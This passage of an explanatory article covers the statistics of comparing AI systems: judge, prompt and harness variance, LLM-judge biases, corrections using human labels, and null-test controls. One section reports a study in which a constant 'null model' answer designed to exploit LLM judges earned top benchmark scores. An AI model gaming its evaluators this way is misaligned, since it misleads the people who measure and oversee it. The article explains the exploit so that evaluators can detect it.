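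The losses may also fall mostly on one group of users. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 items are in Welsh and account for 45 of the 60 losses. The new system would be nearly useless in Welsh, but its overall lead would still be 4 points, with a t of 3.2. Reporting wins and losses by type of item would reveal this.

Right-or-wrong scoring also treats all errors as equally bad. A medical system that recommends a slightly inferior treatment loses one point, and so does one that recommends a fatal dose. Suppose that an ordinary error does one unit of harm and a severe error does 1,000. On 100,000 items, the baseline makes 38,000 errors, of which 10 are severe, and the new system makes 34,000, of which 20 are severe, all on different items from the baseline's:

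| | Baseline | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 37,990 | 33,980 |
| Severe errors | 10 | 20 |
| Total harm | 47,990 | 53,980 |

On the 100,000 items, the new system makes 4,000 fewer errors but does about 12% more harm. This is enough data to establish that the new system is more accurate, but not which system is safer. A split of 20 to 10 in severe errors has a p-value of about 0.1, and a paired test on the harm scores gives a t of only 1.1 in the baseline's favour.

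A test of 1,000 items would probably contain no severe errors by either system. Even with none observed, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, because a system that failed that often would still have about a 5% chance of making no severe errors in 1,000 items. If rare failures are the main concern, evaluators can learn more from items chosen to provoke them than from adding ordinary items, with a separate count of how often each system fails.

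## Would the difference persist with other items, prompts, judges and runs?

A standard error covers only what varied while the researchers collected the data. In the running example the items varied, so the standard error of 1.26 points estimates how much the 4-point lead would vary on another 1,000 items from the same source. Suppose the answers are free text and an LLM judge marks each one right or wrong. The evaluation used one prompt, one judge and one run, so its data contain no information about how the lead would change with a different prompt, judge or run. The t-test in effect assumes that it would not change. Pipeline variance is the variation in a result that comes from choices like these.

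### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Even for items, the right standard error depends on whether the claim is about benchmark accuracy (on this fixed set) or generalised accuracy (on all similar items). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind NIST's announcement, explains that prediction noise affects estimates of both, but data noise affects only estimates of generalised accuracy.

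Two systems can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in general. Suppose a quarter of the variance in the running example is data noise, each system answers every item 20 times, and the lead is only 1 point. The standard error is 0.24 points for benchmark accuracy, which gives a t of 4.1, and 0.67 points for generalised accuracy, which gives a t of 1.5. The new system is almost certainly better on these 1,000 items, but there is little evidence that it would score higher on a new set of 1,000.

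Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. According to NIST, the usual standard error is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The report also fits a generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a model gives each system an ability and each item a difficulty:

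log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the probability that the system gets the item right. The model is "mixed" because it treats the systems as fixed and the item difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. This extra assumption produced narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did, but they are trustworthy only if the assumption is roughly true.

The model also shows where the noise comes from. The tested models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about small tables and a set of questions about logical validity. They answered each table problem more consistently than each logic question, but the table problems differed more from one another. To get a more precise average, an evaluator would do better to add questions to the table set, while repeated answers would help more on the logic set.

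### Intervals based on reruns alone

Many published margins of error do not cover the choice of items, even when readers are likely to assume they do. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, lists several that cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same items. These include the margins reported by MLE-bench and PaperBench, which test AI agents on machine-learning work, by Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, and by the evaluation company Vals.ai. In its system cards, OpenAI resamples attempts at each problem and warns that the resulting intervals can be too narrow.

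The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision of the same tasks, gives margins of about 1.2 to 1.7 points. A 95% margin of 1.4 points could include the uncertainty from the choice of 89 tasks only if an agent's success rate had a standard deviation of less than 7 points from task to task, which is hardly possible for a set that mixes easy and hard tasks. If an agent with a score of 66% always solved some tasks and never solved the others, every rerun would give the same score, but the 95% margin from the choice of 89 tasks would be about 10 points.

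### What cancels in a paired difference

Changing the judge can change both systems' scores a great deal without affecting the comparison:

| | New system | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 66% | 62% | +4 points |
| Judge that is stricter with both systems | 51% | 47% | +4 points |
| Judge that is stricter with the new system | 58% | 60% | −2 points |

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, writes each score as a sum of effects for the system, the item, the judge and their combinations. When two systems share items and judges, subtracting one system's scores from the other's removes the effect of a hard item, a strict judge, or a judge that is strict about a particular item. The system effects remain, along with their interactions with items and judges, such as a judge's preference for one system's way of writing.

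Large effects on single scores do not necessarily threaten a paired test. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared ten reasoning models as judges of 600 question-and-answer pairs. Switching judges changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and using more detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9. If the same judge marked both systems, much of such a shift would cancel, but not all of it, because a judge that passes nearly every answer leaves little room for a gap between them. Hardware has smaller effects. Scores rose by 1.54 points when engineers at Anthropic gave agents five times as much memory on 227 software problems.

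The gap between two systems can change even when the ranking is stable. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench's maintainers fixed faults in 28 of the 89 tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, while the order of the agents barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Terminal-Bench (2026) shows that most but not all agents improved, and that Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1 points. The gap between that agent and any that did not improve therefore changed by at least 12 points.

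Rankings can change too. Messing cites a 2024 study in which slightly reordering the answer choices moved models by up to eight places on an MMLU leaderboard, so the reordering must have affected some models' scores more than others.

### The ceiling on t

Let τ be the standard deviation of the true gap between the two systems from one judge to another. With one judge, the variance of the estimated gap is the usual s_d²/n plus τ², so

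t = d̄ / √(s_d²/n + τ²)

More items shrink s_d²/n but have no effect on τ². If τ is 3 points in the running example, and the 4-point lead and the disagreement rate stay the same:

| Items | Usual t | t allowing for the choice of judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 10.1 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 | 31.8 | 1.33 |

As n grows, t rises toward an upper limit of d̄/τ, here 4/3. Because one judge scored all 100,000 items, they are in effect a single cluster. A rerun with the same judge and fresh items would almost never reverse the result, but one with another judge from the same population would reverse it about one time in six. The same formula applies to the choice of prompt or harness.

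With J judges and the same items, τ² becomes τ²/J and the ceiling on t rises to d̄√J/τ. The researchers also need several judges to estimate τ, the spread of the gap between judges, because one judge gives only one gap. With four judges, an average gap of 4 points and a spread of 3, t is 2.7 even with unlimited items, below the 3.18 threshold for significance from Student's t-distribution. With five judges, t is 3.0 and the threshold is 2.78, so this comparison needs at least five judges.

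### How far gaps move between judges

Anand measured the system-by-judge effect directly. Nine LLM judges each rated every answer from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The items came from three public benchmarks and a set that Anand had chosen because it separated systems well. With one judge and unlimited items, the smallest gap that would reach significance was between 0.40 and 1.09 points, depending on the item set. Since that gap is 1.96τ, τ was between about 0.2 and 0.56 points, or 4% to 11% of the scale. A τ of 3 points out of 100 is therefore not an extreme assumption, though judges may disagree less when they only mark answers right or wrong.

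A bootstrap over items alone would have missed this, because it gave margins of 0.34 to 0.49 points when the true threshold with 30 items and one judge was 0.58 to 1.24. Anand also converted 60 improvements from published papers to the same scale, and their median was 0.28 points. The 17 that used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, had a median of 0.17, and all of them fell below the 0.54 threshold for one judge and 80 items.

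These thresholds depend on which judges are considered reasonable. Anand's nine judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, and the six current models agreed more closely. On MT-Bench, using only those six would reduce τ from about 0.24 to 0.15 points if the spread between systems stayed the same. Even then, with one judge, t for an improvement of 0.17 points could not exceed about 1.1.

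Anand's results for pairwise judging, in which the judge picks the better of two answers, look much more favourable. Four judges compared each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline, in both orders. Systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, and differences between judges were tiny by comparison, so Anand concludes that one judge is enough. That is reasonable for ranking such different systems, but the same estimates imply a τ of about 4.7 percentage points for the gap between two of them. The smallest significant gap was 19.1 points with 30 items, 10.1 with 500 and 9.8 with 805, and its limit is about 9 however many items are used. The median gain in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, which is below that limit. Anand attributes the shortfall to small effects and too few items, but based on these figures, extra items would probably help much less than extra judges.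 The estimates are rough because the final analysis included only 11 systems.

Judges also need to be different enough to count as separate checks. In a second panel of five open-weight models, judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. Using human judges does not necessarily reduce the variation. On one older summarisation task, experts and crowd workers varied more than LLM judges did in which systems they favoured.

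### Messing's decomposition

Messing's "total evaluation error" method starts with a small pilot study that runs every combination of several prompts, judges and settings, then fits a mixed model to estimate how much variance each factor contributes. In applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the corrected standard errors were 2.1 to 3.3 times as large as the usual ones.

The safety application used AILuminate, a benchmark of whether responses to hazardous requests are acceptable. Three LLM judges rated 141 responses, which four models had written to 36 prompts. These were the main contributions to the variance of the average rating:

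| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter than others | 43.8% |
| Some responses are safer than others of the same category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Rewording the judging prompt affects judges differently | 12.4% |
| Rewording the prompt affects all judges alike | under 0.5% |

Judges account for 73% of the variance, and for 68% to 83% if any one judge is left out. But these are shares of the variance in a single average, and a paired comparison would remove the largest share. Messing acknowledges that his model omits the variance that would matter most to a paired comparison, which comes from judges favouring particular systems. Some of this variance is probably included in the 16.7%, because the analysis treats each model's response as a separate item. The figures of 53% to 70% therefore show that published scores are much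 less certain than they look, but they are not suitable for correcting a paired t-statistic.

Messing also examined coverage, using 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Three LLM judges scored each match with five versions of the prompt, and the target was the average over all 15 combinations. The usual 95% intervals from a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but coverage was only 78% with 2,000 matches, because the intervals had narrowed around the answer that one judge and one prompt would give. If the deviations are roughly normal, 78% coverage implies that the true spread was 1.6 times the calculated one and that coverage would fall to about 37% with 20,000 matches.

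Messing's corrected intervals contained the target at least 95% of the time. They can be wider than necessary, because they allow for new judges and prompts while the target was an average over a fixed panel. In simulations with a fixed panel, they contained the target 99% to 100% of the time.

Tests with an answer key can have much less pipeline variance. On MMLU, which needs no judge, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and the prompt terms accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Messing left out a fifth prompt, which did not tell the model to answer with a letter and led to many cut-off responses. Including it and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt terms' share of the variance to 70%. Estimates of prompt variance therefore depend heavily on which prompts researchers consider fair versions of the same test.

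The method also does not isolate the variation that comes from a model's written reasoning, and Messing tried it only on English tasks with models accessed over the internet. It cannot detect when a test leaves out part of its subject, for example when a toxicity test contains no coded hate speech.

### Changing the harness

For agents, Messing treats the harness as part of the prompt. Messing analysed 22,198 Terminal-Bench 2.0 trials of 17 models under six harnesses and compared the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. The published intervals, which cover only variation between reruns, separated four of those pairs, while the corrected intervals overlapped for all 16. Requiring intervals not to overlap is a strict criterion, since a difference can be significant even when they do, but Messing applied it to both sets. Neighbouring models are also the hardest to tell apart,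 so the result does not imply that the top and bottom models are equal.

Part of the change came from treating the 89 tasks as a sample. The rest came from the interaction between model and harness, which had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If this interaction varies independently for each model, the gap between two models varies across harnesses with a standard deviation (τ) of 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points. A comparison under one harness then couldn't show that a gap of less than about 10 points holds generally, however many tasks it used.

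Two other analyses also suggest that the harness is important on this benchmark. *How good is your harness?* found that choosing the best harness improved scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses worked better with some models than with others. In *Benchmarks as Software*, moving an OpenAI model from the harness Codex to Terminus 2 lowered its score by up to 29.9 points on version 2.1. Giving each task more resources closed the gap, so the loss came from time limits rather than the model's ability.

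The effect may be smaller in other settings. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models under three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. The same model's pass rate differed by no more than 8 points between harnesses, although the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

### Repeating the whole run

*Cross-Context Review*, whose first-run results did not all hold up, planted 150 errors in its 30 documents and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them, in a fresh session that saw only the document or under three alternative arrangements. These are the average F1 scores, in percent:

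| Type of review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Same session, once | 25.7 | 28.6 | excluded |
| Same session, twice | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 |
| Fresh session that also saw the original request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 |

The preferred method came first only in run 1, the run used for the published t-tests. When the study averaged each document's scores over the runs, only the advantage over reviewing twice in the same session was still significant, with a p-value of 0.004. The other two comparisons had p-values of 0.057 and 0.26.

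Ordinary prediction noise does not easily explain the change. In run 1, the preferred method led the fresh session with the original request by 13.4 points, with a t of 3.1 and so a standard error of 4.3. In run 3, it trailed by 3.2 points. If the runs were equally noisy, the difference between those two gaps would have a standard error of at most 4.3 × √2, or 6.1 points, so the swing of 16.6 points is about 2.7 standard errors. A swing that large is unusual, though less so when it is the largest of several. Something may have raised or lowered the scores of many documents in a run together, and a standard error calculated within one run cannot include that effect.

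The conclusion also depends on the study's decision to exclude one run. It did so because 92% of the run's recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, which left their origin unclear. In that run, the single same-session review scored only 19.4%. If the study had included it, all three advantages would have been significant.

### An older form of the argument

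In 1973, Clark warned about the same mistake in comparisons of nouns and verbs, where the sample consists of words instead of judges. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that, in extreme cases, the standard tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) gives an example from brain imaging. In data from 111 people, the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, responded more to pictures of faces than to simple shapes, with a z-score of 26. But the data came from only 20 faces and three shapes, and the standard analysis treated the people as a sample and the pictures as fixed. When Westfall and colleagues treated the pictures as a sample too, the z-score fell to 2.8. The z-score for the difference in response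 to angry and fearful faces fell from 3.3 to 0.7.

The drop was much smaller when there were many stimuli. For mental arithmetic, with problems from a pool of more than 7,000, the average z-score across the brain fell only from 8.47 to 8.12. For a language task that gave nearly everyone the same six items, it fell from 4.83 to 2.67. Westfall and colleagues note that with very few stimuli, significance may be impossible to reach even with thousands of participants. A design with one judge and 100,000 items is even more unbalanced than one with three shapes and 111 people.

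Yarkoni later extended the argument to all of psychology in *The generalizability crisis* (2020). Psychologists routinely allow for variation between people, but few allow for variation between stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when their conclusions are meant to cover those too. A published reply, *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), objects that nobody can define the full set of possible ways to measure a psychological concept.

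The same objection applies to τ, because no list exists of all reasonable judges. Removing three judges from the panel changed Anand's estimates considerably. Messing treats judges as fixed because evaluators usually choose them deliberately rather than sampling them from a population. The lack of a defined population is a good reason to distrust a corrected t-statistic reported to two decimal places, but a weaker reason to accept a result that reverses when another reasonable judge marks the same answers.

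### The case for a narrow claim

Some claims do not need to generalise. Westfall and colleagues give the example of a study of single-digit numbers that uses all of them, leaving no others to sample. Similarly, a developer may want to know whether an update has broken any of 1,000 functions that the product must perform. Those functions are the whole population, so the only uncertainty comes from the system's inconsistency on them. A company that will use a model with one particular harness should test with that harness alone, and its results need to generalise only to its future tasks.

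A t-statistic of 32 is excellent evidence that the new system's average is higher on this test set, with this prompt and this judge. That narrow claim is easier to defend than a broader one, but it is seldom what readers want to know. Stanford AIMS Lab observes that people almost never care about the particular items in a benchmark and report the score because they expect it to generalise. Fixed test sets also go out of date. Terminal-Bench, for example, has reached version 4.0 and now changes continuously. Its latest revision removed eight tasks and repaired 19 others.

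Researchers can test a broader claim by reporting the gap separately for each of several unrelated judges, without defining the population of possible judges. Suppose that on 100,000 items three judges give the new system leads of 5, 4 and 3 points. With another pair of systems, the same judges give leads of 9 and 4 points and a deficit of 1. The average lead is 4 points in both cases, and a t-test on the pooled items could give an enormous t-statistic in both. But a t-test on the three gaps gives 6.9 for the first pair and 1.4 for the second, where significance requires 4.3. For the second pair, the three gaps are enough to show that the winner depends on the judge.

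## Could the scoring method have produced the difference?

The t-statistic is calculated from scores alone, so it cannot tell a better output from one that the scoring method favours. If δ is the true average difference and β is the average bonus that the scoring gives the new system, the expected value of t is about

(δ + β) × √n / s_d

Suppose that two systems are equally good, but an LLM judge gives the new system an extra 0.1 points per item. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 point:

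| Items | Expected t |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 31.6 |

Even a very accurate judge can make one of two equally good systems look better. Suppose both systems in the running example answered 620 of the 1,000 items correctly, and the judge's only mistake was to pass 40 of the new system's 380 wrong answers. The new system would score 66% and the baseline 62%, although 98% of the judge's 2,000 verdicts were correct. Real judges are less accurate than that. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench. When the human rater had picked a winner, the judges agreed with that choice 79% to 85% of the time.

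An overall agreement rate doesn't show whether the judges' mistakes favour one system. Adding more judges averages out their random disagreements, but not a bias they share.

### Length, layout and position

Early studies found that LLM judges preferred longer answers regardless of content. Soumik tested newer judges by pairing answers with padded versions about 2.8 times as long, which a fair judge would call ties. The bias score was the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. It ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, so padding could raise a system's score with one judge and lower it with another.

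Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. Values this close to zero are hard to explain, because with about 2,400 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce correlations of 0.01 to 0.02, and a fair judge would show a positive correlation if the longer answers were often more complete. Soumik's controlled pairs are probably better evidence on length bias.

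Layout had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges had a bias of between +0.40 and +0.76 towards answers with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content, while GPT-4o's bias was +0.10. Some preference for formatting may be fair, since it can make an answer easier to read. But on a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

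Position bias affects evaluations in which a judge sees two answers side by side. Norman and colleagues measured it as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. If an evaluation used Qwen 3 8B as the judge and always put the new system in the favoured position, two equally good systems would split the wins 69% to 31%, and 1,000 items would give a t of about 13. Repeating the evaluation would not reveal the bias, because Qwen 3 8B's verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable (test-retest reliability 0.992).

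A judge's position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 4.1 points on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a set of text summaries, and reversing the order of the summaries affected its verdict in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these it chose the summary shown second both times, and in one it chose the summary shown first both times.

### A preference for familiar text

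Testing whether a model favours its own answers is difficult, because they may really be better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. The measure of bias was

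average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own author

On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and all eight showed this bias. Part of the gap arises because the other judges also moved their own answers up, which pushed everyone else's down. If all eight did this equally, each promoted its own answers by about 1.07 places. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, so it does not depend on judges seeing the names. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

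The bias extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), larger models from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged answers by smaller ones. Comparing different judges' support for the same family's answers gave an average bias of 6.7 points towards the judge's own family, and 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. A simpler comparison, of each judge's support for its own family and for the others, mixes bias with answer quality. It gave 16.0 points for Qwen, whose answers were the best of the four, and −0.4 for Yi, whose answers were the worst. With a bias of 6.7 points, two equally good systems would split the wins 56.7% to 43.3%, which gives a t of 4.3 on 1,000 items if there are no ties. That bias is also larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring systems in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that uses an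 LLM judge.

Awuni and colleagues think familiarity may explain much of this. The judges assigned each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability of tokens in other answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. These models are older than Ansari's, and the adjustment does not prove that familiarity is the cause. Still, both studies suggest that a comparison should not use a judge related to only one of the systems.

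### A constant answer that won

A scoring method can produce a large difference by itself. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports an extreme case, in which a "null model" ignored every question and always returned the same text, designed to exploit the LLM judge. It won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after an adjustment for length, and scored 83.0 out of 100 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, all top-ranked results. An unadjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval's 805 items would give a t of about 30.

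The researchers presented this mainly as a proof of concept, and it does not measure how today's judges behave. Position bias was negligible in all five judges that Soumik tested and small in many of the 21 that Norman tested. But judges can still reward irrelevant text. Ansari and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which long medical answers kept their high scores even when the experimenters paired them with unrelated questions.

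Evaluators can check for gross faults of this kind by adding a system that gives the same bland answer to every item. If that system scores well, the real systems' scores need investigation. A low score is only weak reassurance, because a bland answer is not designed to exploit the judge.

### Correcting for order and length

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the judge picks the same answer both times, that answer wins. Otherwise the pair counts as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments, and it doesn't correct for a preference for length, layout or familiar text, because those features stay with the answer when it moves.

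Counting a pair as a tie when the judge picks different winners in the two orders removes the effect of position, but also any real preference the judge had. With a strongly biased judge, this discards much of the evidence. The two orders gave different winners for 55.4% of pairs in Awuni's panel, and for 78.8% with the Gemma judge. Random inconsistency can't explain rates above 50%, because if a judge picks a given answer with probability p in either order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. If position bias turns half the pairs into ties, the measured lead will be about half what an unbiased judge would have found.

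Statisticians can adjust for length by regression. In its simplest form, the analyst fits

d = a + b × (difference in length)

to the paired differences, and a is the estimated lead when both answers are equally long. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes verbosity bias as a persistent issue despite adjustments of this type. The method assumes that length has no value of its own. If the new system's answers are longer because they include necessary detail, the adjustment removes part of a real improvement.

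The cost in precision depends on how consistently one system writes more. The standard error of a is larger than the unadjusted one by a factor of about

√(1 + (average length difference / its standard deviation)²)

if length explains little of the remaining variation. In the Reddit study, GPT-4-Turbo's replies were 83 words longer than the human ones on average, with a standard deviation of 186 words, so the factor would be only 1.1. If one system's answers were 100 words longer with a standard deviation of 25, it would be 4.1. There would be almost no pairs of equal length, and the estimate would depend on extrapolation.

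### Correcting with human labels

A more general approach is to have people mark some of the outputs and use their marks to estimate the judge's errors. Two rates describe a judge that marks answers right or wrong. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses them to correct a pass rate:

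true accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% for both systems. Correcting for these errors changes the new system's accuracy from 66% to 0.46 / 0.70 = 65.7%, and the baseline's from 62% to 0.42 / 0.70 = 60%. The lead grows from 4 points to 5.7, because errors that affect both systems alike shrink the measured gap. But if the specificity is only 70% for the new system, perhaps because its wrong answers sound more convincing, its true accuracy is 0.36 / 0.60 = 60%. The systems are then equally accurate, and correcting both with the same error rates would have increased the false lead from 4 points to 5.7.

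Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
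| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The uncorrected result is in the wrong direction and more than five standard errors from zero. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Dividing by a number so close to zero magnifies every error, so separate error rates gave an interval too wide to be useful.

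Prediction-powered inference, which Fiedler used in a version called PPI++, avoids that division. It starts from the human marks and uses the judge only to make them more precise. Applied to paired differences, it has three steps:

1. People mark both systems' answers on a random sample of items, which gives a human estimate of the lead.
2. The analyst calculates the judge's lead on the same sample and on the full set.
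3. The corrected lead is the human lead + λ × (judge's lead on the full set − judge's lead on the sample), where λ is a weight chosen to minimise the variance.

Suppose the judge's scores on 100,000 items give a lead of 4 points. People then mark 500 of those items, and their marks give a lead of 3 points, while the judge's scores on the same 500 give a lead of 5. With a λ of 0.7, the corrected lead is 3 + 0.7 × (4 − 5) = 2.3 points.

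If the human and judge differences both have a standard deviation of 40 points and their correlation ρ is 0.7, the standard error is about 40 × √(1 − ρ²) / √500 = 1.3 points. The t-statistic falls from 32 to 1.8. Even if the corrected lead had stayed at 4 points, t would be only 3.1. The 100,000 verdicts and 500 human comparisons together give about the same precision as 980 human comparisons, and more verdicts would barely improve it.

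This method assumes that the marked items are a random sample and that the human marks are right, but not that the judge makes similar errors on both systems' outputs. Fiedler found it the most reliable of the methods tested, though in the biology example it overestimated Gemma's lead and its interval did not contain the true value. Human marks can also be uncertain. In Awuni's study, two trained annotators choosing the better of two answers agreed on only 66.5% of 400 pairs.

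### Testing a system against a limit

Two recent methods use human labels to check one system's failure rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether the rate is below a limit such as 25%:

1. People label a small sample of outputs as failures or successes.
2. The analyst uses this sample to estimate how often the judge flags real failures (the true positive rate, TPR) and how often it flags good outputs (the false positive rate, FPR).
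3. The limit α on true failures becomes a limit on the judge's flags: FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.
4. The analyst lowers this limit to allow for sampling error, including the error in both estimated rates.
5. The system passes if the judge flags less than that share of a large second sample.

Suppose the judge flags 80% of failures and 10% of good outputs. A 25% limit on the true failure rate then becomes a 27.5% limit on the share of outputs flagged. With 10,000 judged outputs and 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, the allowance for error lowers that limit to about 22%. A system would need a true failure rate of about 17% or less to pass at least half the time. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, a failure rate of 24% would be low enough. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "Oracle Gap". Here, 98% of the variance comes from the 100 labels. If we ignored the judge and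 tested those labels alone, a system with a failure rate of 18% would pass half the time, so this judge gives no advantage. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which a judge does help.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a constrained maximum-likelihood method meant to give more accurate estimates from a small number of human labels. The method finds the combination of failure rate, TPR and FPR that makes all the human labels and judge verdicts most probable, considering only TPR and FPR values within ranges estimated from the human labels. By default these ranges are 75% intervals, so each will quite often miss the true rate, which biases the result, but the estimates vary less. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative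 when the researchers also grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels.

Both methods assume that the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled and unlabelled samples. Fiedler's biology example shows why an analyst who adapts the methods to compare two systems needs human labels for each system.

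### Controls with a known answer

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, checked a method for measuring whether further training makes a model less safe. A null test compared two independent sets of answers from the same model, and the difference was zero, as it should be. Kaplan then created known differences by training models on medical advice, with the harmful share ranging from none to all. The method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

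The planted differences also showed that the test can miss a real difference in training. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, as it normally does, a version trained on 75% harmful advice behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice, and a clear change appeared only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the model's behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. A tester who didn't know the harmful shares could have taken the zero result as proof that nothing had changed.

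An easy check to add to any evaluation is a null test, in which the baseline answers every item twice and the analyst treats the second set of answers as if it came from the new system. About 5% of such tests should be significant at the 0.05 level. If 20 out of 100 are, the standard error is probably too small. If a single test gives a t of 10, the procedure is treating the two sets differently, for example by always showing the judge the same set first.

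Comparing a system with itself cannot show whether the judge favours a particular system, because both sets of answers have the same style. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when it rates a model before and after a change, provided the biases stay the same. That is plausible for two versions of one model, unless the change also affects the length or layout of the answers. It is much less plausible for systems from different companies.

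Two other controls can test for favouritism:

- Rewrite the baseline's answers in the new system's layout without changing their content, then score them again. Any systematic change in the scores is bias.
- Plant real errors in a random 5% of the baseline's right answers. A perfect judge would lower its score by 5% of what it was, from 62% to 58.9% in the running example. A smaller drop shows that the judge misses some errors.

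### Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers

In the 1940s, the British researcher Samuel Soal tested whether Gloria Stewart could read minds. She tried to guess which of five cards another person was looking at. By chance, she would be right 20% of the time, or about 7,420 times in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. She reportedly guessed correctly 9,410 times, which is 25.8 standard deviations above chance. The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed this result in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability.

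Bayes' rule weights each explanation by its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data if that explanation were true. The data are about 10¹³⁶ times as probable if Stewart could guess correctly 25.36% of the time as they are if Stewart were only guessing at random. If luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations, almost anyone would have to accept telepathy.

But they aren't. Somebody may have recorded the guesses wrongly, left out her bad days, cheated or invented the data. Jaynes groups all of these under "deception", whether deliberate or not, and supposes that they could have produced the reported score as easily as telepathy could. In that case the data do not favour one over the other:

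P(telepathy | data) / P(deception | data) = P(telepathy) / P(deception)

Jaynes put the prior probability of telepathy at 10⁻¹⁰. If the prior probability of deception is one in 1,000, deception remains ten million times as probable as telepathy. More trials with the same success rate would make chance an even less credible explanation but leave this ratio unchanged. The extreme result therefore makes a sceptic confident that something was wrong with the experiment. Jaynes notes that later evidence supported the suspicion of deception in Soal's work.

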